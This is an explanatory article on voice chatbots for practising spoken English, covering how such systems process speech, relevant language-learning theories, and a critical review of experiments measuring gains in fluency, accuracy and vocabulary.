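# Voice chatbots for spoken English practice: what they offer learners and the risks of relying on them

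## How voice chatbots for English practice work

A voice chatbot is a program that holds a spoken conversation with its user. It runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained to produce language using very large amounts of text and sometimes audio. English learners use voice chatbots to rehearse interviews, talk about their day, ask how to say something and find out what they said wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reports that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through voice and dictation. It lists language practice among their uses but gives no separate figure for learners.

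Voice chatbots appeal first because learners get little time to speak English in class. *Voice-Based Chatbots for English Speaking Practice in Multilingual Low-Resource Indian Schools* (Shashidhara, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reports on work in four low-fee private schools in Delhi, with roughly 20 to 45 students to a class. English was the official language of instruction and the textbooks were in English, but the teachers mostly taught in Hindi. If a teacher of 40 students gives half of a 40-minute lesson to students speaking one at a time, each student gets 30 seconds. Pair work gives each student much more time, but the partner is another learner with much the same gaps in their English.

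Richer institutions have a milder version of the problem. The University of Oxford's *Voice Chatbot for Language Learning* project, which began with French, started from the same observation that students practise speaking mostly in class, where they get little time for it. A private tutor solves this for anyone who can pay. In *Speak is getting an interactive new way to practice your language skills* (Schenck, 2026), Andrew Hsu, a cofounder of the language app Speak, says the company's automated tutor grew out of one-to-one calls that were popular with business customers learning English. Speak intends the automated version to be cheaper and more flexible.

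### One spoken turn through a cascaded system

A learner might say "Yesterday I go to, um, my cousin house", pausing for a long time before "um" and pronouncing the first vowel in "cousin" like the one in "cow". ChatFriend, the prototype Shashidhara and colleagues built for the Delhi schools, would handle that sentence in four steps.

In ChatFriend, the student holds down a button on a tablet and speaks. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software, OpenAI's Whisper-1, turns the recording into text. An LLM, GPT-4o-mini, then writes a reply based on the transcript and a prompt, which contains the developers' written instructions and reflects the conversation topic and the student's profile. After a filter checks the reply for unsafe content, a Google speech synthesiser reads it aloud. The screen shows both sides of the conversation as text.

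In a cascaded system, speech recognition, a language model and a speech synthesiser run one after another. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way, and OpenAI says that information could get lost between the models and that replies were slow and stilted.

The LLM in the middle of the system receives words and no sound, so it misses information that matters to a language learner. If a learner says the vowel in "cousin" oddly but the recogniser still prints the right word, the LLM gets no sign of the odd vowel. The better a recogniser copes with foreign accents, the less evidence of the accent reaches the LLM, which writes the feedback. An ordinary transcript also leaves out pauses, such as two seconds of silence before an "um", and may leave out the "um" itself.

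Grammar mistakes survive transcription best, since saying "go" for "went" changes the words. But a recogniser favours likely word sequences, so it can transcribe "my cousin house" as "my cousin's house", removing the mistake before the chatbot can respond to it. (The technical tests discussed later address how often recognition and correction fail.) Some products add another stage that could remove learners' mistakes. The tutoring app Langua has an optional setting that uses AI to repair transcription errors, according to LanguaTalk's *See the latest updates on Langua*. A repair tool that sees only text may have trouble telling the recogniser's errors from the learner's.

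The cascade still has advantages. Because everything passes through text, developers can filter it, teachers can read it, and learners can review it afterwards, as they did with the transcripts in the Oxford project. Developers can also add a separate program to the chain to score the recording for pronunciation.

### Speech-to-speech models

A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio without a separate transcription step. In openly described designs, such as Moshi, which the lab Kyutai released in 2024, software cuts the incoming sound into very short slices and turns each into numerical codes. The model predicts further codes, much as a text model predicts the next word, and a decoder turns the predicted codes into speech.

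Such a model can receive the vowel that sounds like the one in "cow", the two-second silence and the "um", and no recogniser has corrected the learner's grammar first. The design therefore keeps much of the information that the cascade discards, though the model may not use it.

The model may not use that material. A good conversation partner understands people in spite of their accents, and a model trained for smooth conversation may ignore the features a pronunciation teacher would correct. OpenAI's published tests of GPT-Live, the family of speech-to-speech models behind ChatGPT Voice since July 2026, covered how natural the conversation felt, expert-level science questions, web search and telephone support tasks. None of them measured whether the model detects a mispronounced vowel or a missing possessive.

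GPT-Live, one of the newest systems, handles the talking but hands harder questions to a second model, which OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) describes as a text model. A learner who asks for a careful account of every mistake in the last five minutes might well trigger this handover. The answer would then probably be based on the words alone, as in a cascade.

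### How the system decides that a turn has ended

People in conversation mostly know when it is their turn to speak, but a chatbot needs a rule to decide. The rule matters more for learners than for fluent speakers because learners pause mid-sentence to look for words.

The simplest solution is to leave the decision to the user. ChatFriend's students held down a button while they spoke and released it when they had finished. Anthropic's *Using voice mode*, the help page for its assistant Claude, recommends a similar push-to-talk setting for noisy places, where the hands-free mode has trouble with several voices. A button gives learners as much time to think as they need, but it makes the exchange feel less like conversation and doesn't let them practise interrupting.

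Hands-free systems have usually relied on silence to judge when a speaker has finished. Suppose a chatbot replies after 0.8 seconds of silence, and a learner says "Yesterday I" and then needs 1.5 seconds to think of a verb. The chatbot treats "Yesterday I" as the whole turn and answers it. Raising the limit to two seconds would let the learner finish the sentence, but it would also delay every reply by at least two seconds, even after a simple "yes". ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, the predecessor of GPT-Live, was a speech-to-speech model that still worked this way. OpenAI acknowledges that a brief pause or some background noise could make it speak at the wrong moment.

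GPT-Live belongs to a newer type of model called full-duplex, which takes in and produces sound at the same time. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, compares the change to going from a walkie-talkie to a telephone. Many times a second, the model chooses whether to speak, keep listening, break in or offer a short "mhmm", so it does not need a fixed silence limit to decide when to reply. In early evaluations of GPT-Live-1, Speak found almost 80% fewer interruptions of learners than with its earlier turn-based systems. A reduction is what one would expect from the design, but the exact figure deserves little weight because it is a company's own figure, published in a supplier's announcement without the number of learners or a definition of an interruption.

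### General assistants, tutoring apps and research prototypes

The voice chatbots most people already have are general assistants, such as ChatGPT Voice and Gemini Live. ChatGPT Voice runs on GPT-Live-1 for paying users and on a smaller version, GPT-Live-1 mini, for free users (OpenAI, *GPT-Live System Card*, 2026). Since 23 September 2026, it can also use OpenAI's GPT-6 models (Hall, *OpenAI just upgraded ChatGPT Voice in three ways*, 2026). Google's Gemini Live moved to Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking the same month (Li, *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep*, 2026).

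Google announced the next generation, Gemini 4 Live, on 2 December (Li and Crew, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*). In the company's tests, it starts speaking after 0.39 seconds (Levytam, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Live With Faster Voice Responses and Live Translation*). Fast replies make a chat more pleasant, but the chatbot may still interrupt a learner who pauses to think. Anthropic updated Claude's voice mode in July 2026. Bonifacic (2026, *Claude's voice mode just got smarter*) wrote that the mode had not been the most reliable and that the update should help.

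All of these chatbots will act as an English tutor if the user asks. Otherwise, they respond to what the learner meant, so a learner who wants corrections, slower speech or harder vocabulary has to know to request them, and may have to repeat the request when the conversation drifts.

Dedicated tutoring apps make those decisions in advance. Speak's AI Tutor Calls, launched on 20 October 2026 for learners of English and Spanish, are a fair example. A call lasts eight to ten minutes. The learner picks the subject, such as a business meeting or a coming holiday, and can ask questions during the call. The program keeps a memory of earlier calls, so a conversation can resume days later, and it tracks recurring mistakes to direct practice towards them. Full access requires the app's more expensive subscription. Speak also scores progress with its "Speak Level" fluency metrics, which Android Authority's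 *Can't stick with Duolingo?* (2025) describes. Such a score is useful for motivation, but it is the app's own measure and no substitute for an outside test.

Langua lets learners choose how they receive corrective feedback, which is any response indicating, directly or indirectly, that something they said was wrong. Its tutor can correct subtly, correct every error, or save its comments until the call is over. A subtle correction is often a recast, which repeats the learner's sentence in correct form without naming the mistake, as in "Oh, you went to your cousin's house?" The same underlying model can produce any of these styles, so two apps that use it may teach quite differently.

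Researchers build prototypes to study a particular group or kind of practice. ChatFriend let students ask for help in Hindi and gave English translations or explanations. The Oxford team tried custom versions of ChatGPT, then wrote a separate application. It concluded that use in specific disciplines would need careful prompts to keep replies from becoming general or wordy. Prototypes also become outdated quickly. Shashidhara and colleagues presented their study in April 2026, but full-duplex conversation was not publicly available when they ran it. Published research is therefore likely to cover technology a generation or two older than what is now on phones. It may understate how smooth current practice feels, and it leaves open whether learners now learn more.

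### How studies measure speaking

A chatbot may improve one aspect of a learner's speaking without improving another. Fluency is the speed and smoothness of speech, which researchers measure in words or syllables per minute and in the number and length of pauses. Accuracy is freedom from error, often measured as the number of mistakes per 100 words. Listeners commonly rate pronunciation by how easily they understand the speaker. Vocabulary measures track how varied the speaker's words are. Interactional competence is the ability to take turns, respond, fix misunderstandings and other problems, and keep a conversation going, so testing it requires a conversation partner. Many studies have examiners give one overall mark instead of measuring these skills separately.

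Here are invented results for one learner, from one minute of speech before and after a month of practice:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | 80 | 100 |
| Pauses longer than half a second | 14 | 9 |
| Grammar mistakes | 8 | 10 |
| Mistakes per 100 words | 10 | 10 |
| Different words among the first 80 | 48 | 49 |

The learner now speaks 25% faster and pauses less. They make more mistakes in total, but their accuracy has not changed, and their vocabulary has hardly changed. Whether this looks like a success or a failure would depend on whether a study reported only words per minute or only accuracy.

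To compare groups tested on different scales, researchers convert results into an effect size: the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores. Suppose 20 learners who practised with a chatbot average 66 out of 100 on a speaking test, 20 others average 60, and the standard deviation (a measure of how far scores typically lie from the average) is 10 in both groups. Then

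$$d = \frac{66 - 60}{10} = 0.6$$

This number is Cohen's d, which is slightly too large in small samples. Hedges's g corrects for this and is about 0.59 here. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.6 means the average chatbot learner scored higher than roughly 73% of the other group. Second-language researchers commonly treat a d of about 0.4 as small, 0.7 as medium and 1.0 as large.

An effect size like this depends as much on the spread of scores as on the gap between the groups. The same six-point gap in a very mixed class, with a standard deviation of 20, would give a d of only 0.3. Chance can also have a large effect on results from small groups. With 20 learners in each group, the 95% confidence interval around a d of 0.6 (the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the result) runs from about zero to 1.2.

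An effect size also doesn't show what caused the difference. In a randomised experiment, chance decides which learners use the chatbot, so learners who are keen, have a good ear for language or have helpful parents tend to be spread evenly across the groups, more reliably when the groups are larger. A quasi-experiment compares groups formed without randomly assigning individuals, typically two existing classes. If the chatbot class was already four points ahead at the start, four of the six points in the example may have nothing to do with the chatbot. Researchers can measure that head start with a test beforehand and adjust for it, but the test doesn't help if one class has a better teacher during the experiment.

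Even in a perfectly randomised study, the result depends on what the comparison group does. If chatbot users get ten extra minutes of speaking a day and everyone else gets none, the study measures the combined effect of the chatbot and the extra speaking time. To separate the two, researchers need a comparison group that spends the same ten minutes talking to a classmate or a tutor.

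## What theories of language learning predict

A chatbot could give a learner more than extra speaking time. According to theories of how people learn a second language (L2), meaning any language after their first, learners also benefit from speech they can understand, pressure to build whole sentences, corrections, and a partner they dare to talk to. Researchers developed most of these theories in the 1980s and 1990s by studying conversations between people, so some of these mechanisms may not work when one speaker is a program.

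### Learning from misunderstandings

The linguist Stephen Krashen held that people acquire a language by understanding messages in it. In the early 1980s, Michael Long asked how learners come to understand messages that are too hard for them at first. He proposed that much of this understanding comes from conversation, an idea known as the interaction hypothesis. If a partner asks "Do you commute?" and the learner replies "Commute?", the partner might try again with "Do you travel to work by train?" The learner now has a fair idea of what "commute" means. Researchers call this process of asking, repeating and rephrasing "negotiation of meaning". In his 1996 version of the hypothesis, Long gave more weight to attention, arguing that trouble with a word makes learners notice it just when they want to know what it means.

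The evidence for the hypothesis was thin for a long time. Swain (1997), in *Collaborative Dialogue*, pointed out that many studies had shown that negotiation made speech easier for learners to understand, but almost none had shown that it helped them learn more of the language. The exception Swain cited covered only the meanings of concrete nouns. The benefit may also depend on the learner's level. Teresa Pica found that learners with weaker comprehension understood spoken directions best when they took part in the negotiation, while stronger learners could follow them whether they took part, watched, or just heard the reworded version.

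A chatbot should be good at helping when the learner doesn't understand. It will explain "commute" as often as the learner asks, so the hypothesis predicts that learners who ask will understand more and gain some new vocabulary, especially weaker learners. Exchanges in which the partner fails to understand the learner are harder to get with a chatbot.

### Learning by having to speak

Merrill Swain's output hypothesis grew out of research on children in Canadian French immersion schools, which teach ordinary subjects in French. After six or seven years of lessons in French they could understand, the pupils still made many grammatical mistakes. They seldom spoke at length in class, and their teachers seldom pushed them to say more than they comfortably could.

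Swain's explanation was that speaking demands work that listening doesn't. In a talk reported by JALT, a Japanese association of language teachers, Swain argued that listeners can understand a message from context and vocabulary without using its grammar. A learner who hears "Yesterday I went to school" can understand the sentence from "yesterday" and "school", but needs the past tense of "go" to say it accurately.

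Swain listed four ways that speaking or writing may help learners. Practice makes them more fluent, which Swain called uncontroversial. Producing a sentence can show them what they don't know. It also lets them test a guess about the language by seeing how the listener reacts. Finally, talking about the language itself may help them grasp a rule. The last three concern accuracy more than fluency.

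To test whether learners notice gaps, Swain and Lapkin asked immersion pupils of about 13 to think aloud while writing a newspaper article in French, without a dictionary or help. The pupils noticed gaps and tried to work out solutions. In a study by Pica and colleagues, which Swain cites as evidence that learners test their guesses, learners changed more than a third of their utterances after a partner asked them to clarify or confirm what they meant.

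Learners can change a sentence on the spot without learning from it, though. In the first phase of the experiment in *Testing the Output Hypothesis* (1999), learners noticed the target structure and used it straight away, but they showed no gain on the test afterwards. They improved only after a second phase of tasks. A review, *Comprehensible output, from occurrence to acquisition*, reported that after more than a decade there was still a severe lack of data showing that output had any effect on learning. Most studies had recorded how often learners modified their speech but had not tested what they retained.

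So the output hypothesis gives a fairly safe prediction about fluency and a less certain one about grammar, because any chatbot that gets learners talking provides practice, but whether it pushes them depends on its design. A chatbot that asks "How was your day?" and accepts "Good" demands nothing of the learner's grammar, while asking for the whole story of a missed train demands quite a lot.

### Four ways to correct "Yesterday I go to school"

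Corrections could fill some of the gap. *Corrective Feedback and Learner Uptake* (Lyster and Ranta, 1997) classified how four French immersion teachers responded to mistakes in 18.3 hours of primary school lessons. The table applies four of these types of response to an English sentence and gives the results from the French classes. The last column counts corrections by classmates as well as by the learner who made the mistake.

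| Type | Possible reply to "Yesterday I go to school" | Share of all feedback | Followed by any student response | Followed by a corrected form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recast | "Oh, you went to school yesterday." | 55% | 31% | 18% |
| Explicit correction | "You should say 'went', not 'go'." | 7% | 50% | 36% |
| Elicitation | "Yesterday I...?" | 14% | 100% | 46% |
| Clarification request | "Sorry?" | 11% | 88% | 28% |

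The remaining feedback consisted of hints about the rule ("Is that the past tense?") and plain repetition of the mistake ("I go?").

Recasts and explicit corrections give the learner the correct form, "went". Elicitation and clarification requests leave the learner to find it, which fits Swain's theory better. A clarification request is the vaguest of the four, because "Sorry?" might refer to the grammar, the pronunciation or background noise. That may be why learners responded to clarification requests so often but gave a correct response much less often.

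The low figures for recasts need careful reading. When feedback of any type got no response, it was usually because the teacher had carried on talking. A chatbot that says "Oh, you went to school yesterday. What did you study?" likewise leaves no room for the learner to repeat "went". And a learner may take in a recast silently, or repeat it without understanding what was wrong. Repeating "went" at this point is uptake, the reuse of words or structures the partner has just supplied, and it doesn't prove lasting learning. (Lyster and Ranta use "uptake" more broadly, for any response to the correction.)

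Researchers still disagree about how to compare types of feedback. Goo and Mackey argued that recasts are so different from other feedback that researchers should stop comparing the two. Lyster and Ranta published a reply rejecting both that criticism and the claim that the relationship between recasts and learning was already settled.

According to *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (Šekrst and Kovačić, 2026), LLM feedback typically reformulates the learner's sentence at once, often without first prompting the learner to repair it. If voice chatbots do the same, a learner may hear the correct form, such as "went", many times but rarely have to retrieve it from memory.

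### Fear of judgement and willingness to speak

Learners who stay silent get none of these benefits, and anxiety can keep them silent. In *Foreign Language Classroom Anxiety*, Horwitz, Horwitz and Cope (1986) described students who froze when called on, sat in the last row or skipped class. They traced part of the problem to fear of negative evaluation, because students are constantly judged in language classes and the teacher is often the only fluent speaker in the room. They also drew on Krashen's affective filter, the idea that anxious learners take in less of the language they hear.

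Horwitz and colleagues surveyed 75 students in beginners' Spanish classes at the University of Texas. About two thirds disagreed with the statement that they didn't worry about making mistakes in class, and 49% said they started to panic when they had to speak without preparation. Only 10% were afraid that other students would laugh at them. A chatbot removes the classmates, but the learner still has to speak without preparation. It also doesn't remove another source of anxiety the researchers identified, the discomfort articulate adults feel when they can present only a simplified version of themselves in the new language.

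*Conceptualizing Willingness to Communicate in a L2* (MacIntyre, Dörnyei and colleagues, 1998) includes fear in a larger model. It defines willingness to communicate as readiness to speak the second language with a particular person at a particular moment. Every student who raises a hand in class is willing, even if the teacher calls on only one. The model is a pyramid of six layers, with personality and relations between language groups at the bottom and actual use of the language at the top. Willingness is just below use. Its two immediate causes are a desire to communicate with that specific person and momentary self-confidence, which combines feeling able to communicate with not feeling anxious.

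In this model, speakers tend to be more anxious with more listeners, and unfamiliar situations make them doubt their ability. A chatbot offers one listener and a situation that soon becomes familiar, so confidence should rise. Desire is harder to predict. MacIntyre and colleagues linked it to wanting a relationship with the other person or wanting something from them. Miao and Hu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted speaking in Spanish as a foreign language*, suggest that follow-up questions and a continuing topic can give learners a reason to keep talking to an AI partner. That seems plausible for a ten-minute call, but it is less clear whether the desire to talk would last for months with no friendship developing and nothing practical to gain from the exchange.

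### When the partner is too easy to talk to

The optimistic case for voice chatbots is that they give learners a patient partner that understands almost everything they say and never laughs at them. But each of these qualities may also remove something learners need.

"Yesterday I go to school" is clear despite the wrong tense, and LLMs are very good at understanding much worse sentences. If the chatbot always guesses correctly, the learner never has to negotiate meaning. Human partners would also understand this sentence, because "yesterday" tells them when the event happened. Misunderstandings push learners to improve their vocabulary and pronunciation more than their verb endings.

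Teachers avoid this problem by asking for a better form even when they have understood the student. Lyster and Ranta describe a French immersion teacher whose student referred to part of a letter as "the thing at the bottom". The teacher repeated the phrase, and the student came up with "the final closing". A learner can ask a chatbot to do something similar: "When I use the wrong tense, don't correct me. Ask me to say it again, and wait."

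Instructions can make a large difference to LLM feedback. In a small written test by Šekrst and Kovačić, telling the models about the subject, topic and expected style raised their detection of unsuitable technical wording from 21% to 89%. This doesn't show that a voice chatbot would keep asking learners to correct their mistakes throughout a conversation. The chatbot would also have to detect each mistake, which speech recognition may already have removed. If it asks for clarification because it misheard, the learner may change a sentence that was right. Asking the learner for the correct form seems better than saying "Sorry?", as long as the chatbot supplies the answer when the learner can't, since they may never have learned the word.

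Horwitz and colleagues gave teachers two options: help students cope with a stressful situation, or make it less stressful. A chatbot does the second because it doesn't judge the learner. It does the first only if the confidence learners gain carries over to speaking with people. It could, since a learner who has rehearsed an interview twenty times has some grounds for feeling able to answer the questions. But a real interviewer may frown, interrupt or give the job to someone else. In a classroom, according to *Situated Willingness to Communicate in An L2*, other students' reactions and the group's patterns of talk and silence also influence who speaks. A chatbot can play a rude interviewer on request, but the learner knows that nothing depends on the result. Chatbot practice makes more sense as a first step before speaking to a classmate and then to a group than as a replacement for either.

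Learners can also avoid grammar they find difficult. Someone unsure of relative clauses can say "I met a woman. She lives next door" instead of "I met the woman who lives next door." Both versions are correct, so an app that counts mistakes would find nothing wrong. Jacquelyn Schachter argued in 1974 that counting errors can miss this kind of avoidance, after comparing how speakers of four languages used English relative clauses. Chinese and Japanese speakers made fewer mistakes than Persian and Arabic speakers but also used the clauses less, which Schachter took as a sign that they found them difficult and avoided them.

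Kamimoto, Shimura and Kellerman (1992), in *A second language classic reconsidered*, replied that Schachter's figures neither proved nor disproved avoidance. Some of the learners may have used such clauses less in their first language as well. Even so, error counts can mislead, because few errors may mean few attempts, whatever the reason. Horwitz and colleagues cite research by Kleinmann in which highly anxious learners of English attempted different types of grammatical structure from less anxious ones. If a chatbot makes learners bolder, they may attempt more difficult sentences and make more mistakes while improving. A fair test would therefore count attempts at difficult structures as well as errors, and include some tasks that are hard to complete without those structures.

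The best reply to all these objections is the amount of practice chatbots offer. A learner who talks for half of an eight-minute call speaks for four minutes, eight times the 30 seconds available to each student in the earlier example of a class of 40. Even easy, uncorrected conversation gives practice in finding words quickly. But it may also help learners produce errors such as "Yesterday I go" faster, and Swain distinguished the value of practice for fluency from the saying that practice makes perfect.

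### Two predictions to check

Fluency should improve more readily than accuracy, because all speaking practises fluency. For accuracy to improve, the learner has to attempt the structure, the chatbot has to detect the mistake and respond usefully, and the learner has to notice and remember the response. Experiments would count against this prediction if learners' mistakes fell as readily as their speaking speed rose, particularly with a chatbot that only chats. If Swain is right that pushing learners helps, chatbots that make them repair their own sentences should improve accuracy more than those that just keep the conversation going.

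Learners' anxiety should fall first when they speak with the machine, then perhaps with familiar people, and last with a stranger who is grading them. To test this, researchers have to ask about each situation separately. Wang and Li (2026), in *AI-Assisted Speaking Practice and Human-Directed Communicative Readiness*, distinguish readiness to speak with people from readiness to speak with AI, although they did not observe their participants in conversation with people. Learners may also become more willing to speak even if their anxiety has not fallen. Miao and Hu's beginners in Spanish ended their course more willing to speak than a comparison class, but not measurably less anxious.

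## Experiments on whether speaking improves

A convincing test of a voice chatbot needs random assignment, equal speaking time, an exam that neither group has rehearsed, and examiners who don't know who used the chatbot. Researchers have usually met only some of these requirements. Most report that chatbot users improved more, but the size of the advantage seems to depend heavily on what the other learners did instead.

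### A randomised trial against human tutors

Cheon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Agents in Language Learning*, compared a voice chatbot with regular calls with a private tutor. They recruited 363 people through online student communities in South Korea and randomly assigned them to three groups of 121. For four weeks, one group had 20-minute voice calls with native English-speaking tutors three times a week, another used a chatbot app on the same schedule, and the third could use the app as much as they liked. The chatbot corrected grammar and suggested alternative expressions during the conversation, then gave overall feedback at the end.

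Everyone took a mock speaking test before and after the four weeks, with different questions each time. It was based on TOEIC, an English exam that many Korean students take. Software transcribed the answers, and the researchers calculated each person's type-token ratio, a measure of how varied their vocabulary was:

$$\text{type-token ratio} = \frac{\text{number of different words}}{\text{total number of words}} \times 100$$

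The outcome was the percentage change in this ratio. With unlimited AI, the change was 5.90 percentage points better than with tutors (95% confidence interval about 1 to 11). With time-limited AI, it was 2.52 points better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Cheon and colleagues interpret the stronger result for unlimited AI as a benefit of learning at one's own pace. Their records of how much people practised don't support this very well:

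| Group | People assigned | People left after exclusions | Average number of sessions | Average total practice | Median total practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tutors | 121 | 99 | 10.6 | 211 minutes | 220 minutes |
| Time-limited AI | 121 | 72 | 6.2 | 104 minutes | 71 minutes |
| Unlimited AI | 121 | 77 | 6.3 | 99 minutes | 75 minutes |

Unlimited access may have made no difference. Learners who had it practised about as much as those on a schedule, and the 3.4-point gap between the two AI groups is not much bigger than the typical chance error in either group's estimate (about 2.6 points).

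On average, AI users practised for about half as long as learners with tutors, yet did at least as well on the vocabulary measure. If they had really learned as much, the chatbot would be a more efficient way to practise.

An app is easier to ignore than a call from a tutor who is waiting. Cheon and colleagues excluded people who dropped out and people with extreme values, which removed 18% of the tutored group and 40% and 36% of the two AI groups. Others then skipped the survey or the final test, so the main analysis covers only 181 people, half of those who started. If less motivated learners quit the app but kept answering their tutor's calls, the remaining groups would differ in motivation despite random assignment. The researchers acknowledge the uneven dropout but leave its effect on the results to future research.

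The researchers adjusted the 5.90 figure for how long and how often each person practised, so it estimates the gap between an AI user and a tutored learner who practised equally. That comparison is odd, because getting people to practise is part of a tutor's job. The paper doesn't give the unadjusted difference, which could be smaller.

### Why longer answers lower the type-token ratio

A more basic problem with the outcome measure, the type-token ratio, is that it can fall when a speaker says more. Suppose an examiner asks two people how they get to work. One replies, "I take the bus to work because it is cheap." All ten words are different, so the ratio is 100. The other gives the same answer and adds, "The bus is slow but I read on the bus." Only four of the added words ("slow", "but", "read" and "on") haven't already appeared, so the longer answer has 14 different words out of 20 and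 a ratio of 70.

The second speaker used more distinct words but scored much lower. The longer people talk, the larger the share of repeated words, because everyone, including fluent speakers, has to keep reusing words like "the", "is" and "I".

Suppose two learners each begin the month with a 100-word answer containing 60 different words, a ratio of 60. After four weeks with a tutor, one speaks faster and produces 120 words, 68 of them different, so the ratio falls 5.6% to 56.7. The other uses a chatbot and doesn't change. On Cheon and colleagues' measure, the chatbot user finishes 5.6 percentage points ahead, nearly the whole advantage they reported, even though only the tutored learner improved.

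These numbers are invented, but the situation is realistic. The TOEIC speaking test allows a fixed time for each answer, so learners who become more fluent fit in more words. The tutored learners had about twice as much practice, which should improve fluency more readily than any other skill. The paper gives no word counts, so readers can't tell whether their answers got longer. Comparing the same number of words from every answer would have avoided this problem, as in the earlier invented results, which used each learner's first 80 words.

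Cheon and colleagues tried a second measure, the share of words that a speaker uses exactly twice, which they describe as independent of length. This share was 17.9% higher with unlimited AI, but the confidence interval just includes zero. It also isn't obvious that using more words exactly twice makes someone a better speaker.

The abstract highlights a 9.53% improvement among learners with below-average English. That figure is how much more unlimited AI helped learners in the lower half of the sample than those in the upper half, and it is based on about 145 people. The dividing line was around 850 out of 990 on the TOEIC, so many of the "below-average" learners already had good English, and the result provides little evidence about beginners.

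The trial also doesn't settle whether chatbots help by making learners less afraid of judgement, as theories of anxiety suggest they might. Cheon and colleagues estimated that lower fear accounted for 1.16 points of the AI groups' advantage, but the confidence interval again includes zero. The trial provides better evidence about habits than about speaking, with people practising far less when nobody was waiting for their call.

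### Equal lesson time, unequal speaking time

*AI for English speaking practice* (Nguyen, 2025) reports a much larger effect from much more practice. The participants were 240 second-year students at four Vietnamese universities, half of them English majors. For 16 weeks, the treatment group spent 30 minutes a day, five days a week, using SpeakAI, an app that held simulated conversations, corrected speech and adjusted its difficulty to the learner. The control group spent the same time on paired dialogues, presentations and guided discussions. According to usage logs and observations, the treatment group did 142 minutes of practice a week and the control group did 139.

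The outcome measure was a speaking test from IELTS, an international English exam. The SpeakAI group improved more, with an effect size of 1.11. If scores follow a bell curve, the average SpeakAI user did better than about 87% of the control group.

This design is stronger than the Korean one in several ways. Students in the treatment group practised for about 38 hours, compared with an average of under two hours for Cheon and colleagues' AI users. The groups lost similar shares of their members, 16.7% and 15.8%. Nguyen calls the study a quasi-experiment and writes that randomisation was impractical, but also reports randomly assigning students after sorting them by major, English level and university. If the assignment was random, differences between the groups at the start are unlikely to explain the result.

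The control condition raises more doubt, because both groups practised for the same number of minutes but the chatbot group probably spent more of them speaking. Paired dialogues give students about as much speaking time as a chatbot does, but discussions and presentations leave most of them listening. SpeakAI also corrected its users, which classmates can't always do. The effect of 1.11 may therefore combine extra speaking, extra corrections and tasks at a more suitable level.

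In another experiment, students who practised with a chatbot had more time to speak than students who shared a teacher. Guan, Zhang and Gu (2024), in *Examining generative AI–mediated informal digital learning of English practices*, randomly divided 48 students at a technology-focused Chinese university into two groups, which met for two hours a week over ten weeks. In one group, each student practised alone with Lucy, a character in the Chinese AI program iFlytek Spark. In the other, 24 students shared an experienced IELTS teacher, who asked exam questions and corrected the answers. In interviews, a student who practised with Lucy said "the entire two hours is mine," while one of the teacher's students recalled answering four or five questions a session.

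The groups began with almost identical scores, about 5.2 on the nine-band scale of an IELTS-style speaking test. Both improved, and the chatbot group scored significantly higher at the end. Two examiners who had taught neither group marked the tests. The comparison is useful for a college that can afford one teacher for 24 students. It can't show that Lucy is a better conversation partner than a person, because most of the teacher's students spent most of the session listening.

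A smaller study in Georgia came closer to matching the two groups' activities. Kintsurashvili, Pipia and Prado (2026), in *Integrating an AI chatbot to enhance English language speaking skills*, followed 40 intermediate first-year students for 12 weeks. Both groups had four hours of English a week with the same textbook. For one of those hours, 20 students did speaking tasks with Microsoft Copilot on their phones while a teacher supervised. The other 20 did parallel tasks with classmates and the teacher. Three raters then scored the students' fluency, pronunciation, grammar and vocabulary.

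Average scores rose by 2.60 points in the Copilot group and 1.70 in the control group. The paper gives p-values below 0.001 alongside both results, but these show only that students with high scores before the course also tended to have high scores after it, so they are not evidence that Copilot helped. The paper does not report a test of whether one group improved more than the other.

The paper does list every student's scores, so anyone can run the missing test. The Copilot group gained 0.9 points more than the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.25 to 1.55 and a p-value of about 0.008, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The table wrongly gives a gain of 2 for one control student who went from 5 to 9, but the group average is correct. The cause of the difference is less clear, since the paper doesn't explain how the researchers divided the students,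 and some of the Copilot group kept practising with the chatbot in their free time.

The apparent size of the effect depends on which standard deviation researchers divide by, and they report both results as d. Students' scores before the course had a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so 0.9 points is an effect of roughly 0.4, which is small by the usual standards in this field. Their gains varied much less, with a standard deviation of about 1, and dividing by that figure gives an effect of 0.9, which is close to large.

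### Fluency and accuracy

If extra speaking time explains much of these gains, fluency should improve more than accuracy. *AI-assisted speaking instruction and English as a foreign language learners’ oral accuracy* (Wang and Ganapathy, 2026) tested fluency and accuracy separately in two existing classes of 40 students at a Chinese vocational college, both taught by the same English teacher. One class used Doubao, a chatbot from ByteDance, for role-plays and conversations over 14 weeks. The other had ordinary lessons with explanations from the teacher, classroom practice and conversation with classmates. Before and after the teaching period, two experienced teachers rated each student on short speaking tasks related to the course, using five-point scales.

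| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency, Doubao class | 3.23 | 4.30 |
| Fluency, ordinary class | 3.03 | 3.50 |
| Accuracy, Doubao class | 3.75 | 3.78 |
| Accuracy, ordinary class | 3.48 | 3.33 |

After adjusting for starting scores, Wang and Ganapathy found a clear difference in fluency (p < 0.001) and no significant difference in accuracy (p = 0.102). This fits the earlier prediction, especially because Doubao corrected students only occasionally and most tasks were about getting a message across. With 40 students in each group, the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. Still, it suggests that 14 weeks of chatting alone won't do much for grammar.

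The Doubao class also practised more. Students used the chatbot in lessons and at home, typically for 20 to 30 minutes two or three times a week. That adds up to about 9 to 21 hours over 14 weeks, some of it on top of normal lessons. Practising with a classmate for the same extra time might have improved their fluency just as much.

Nguyen's results are broadly similar. According to the abstract, SpeakAI helped with the performance side of speaking more than the knowledge side. Kintsurashvili and colleagues, by contrast, report that their Copilot users used articles, prepositions and auxiliary verbs better. But they base this on a combined score and classroom observation, and acknowledge that the experiment didn't isolate grammar. A teacher was also there to help students interpret the chatbot's suggestions.

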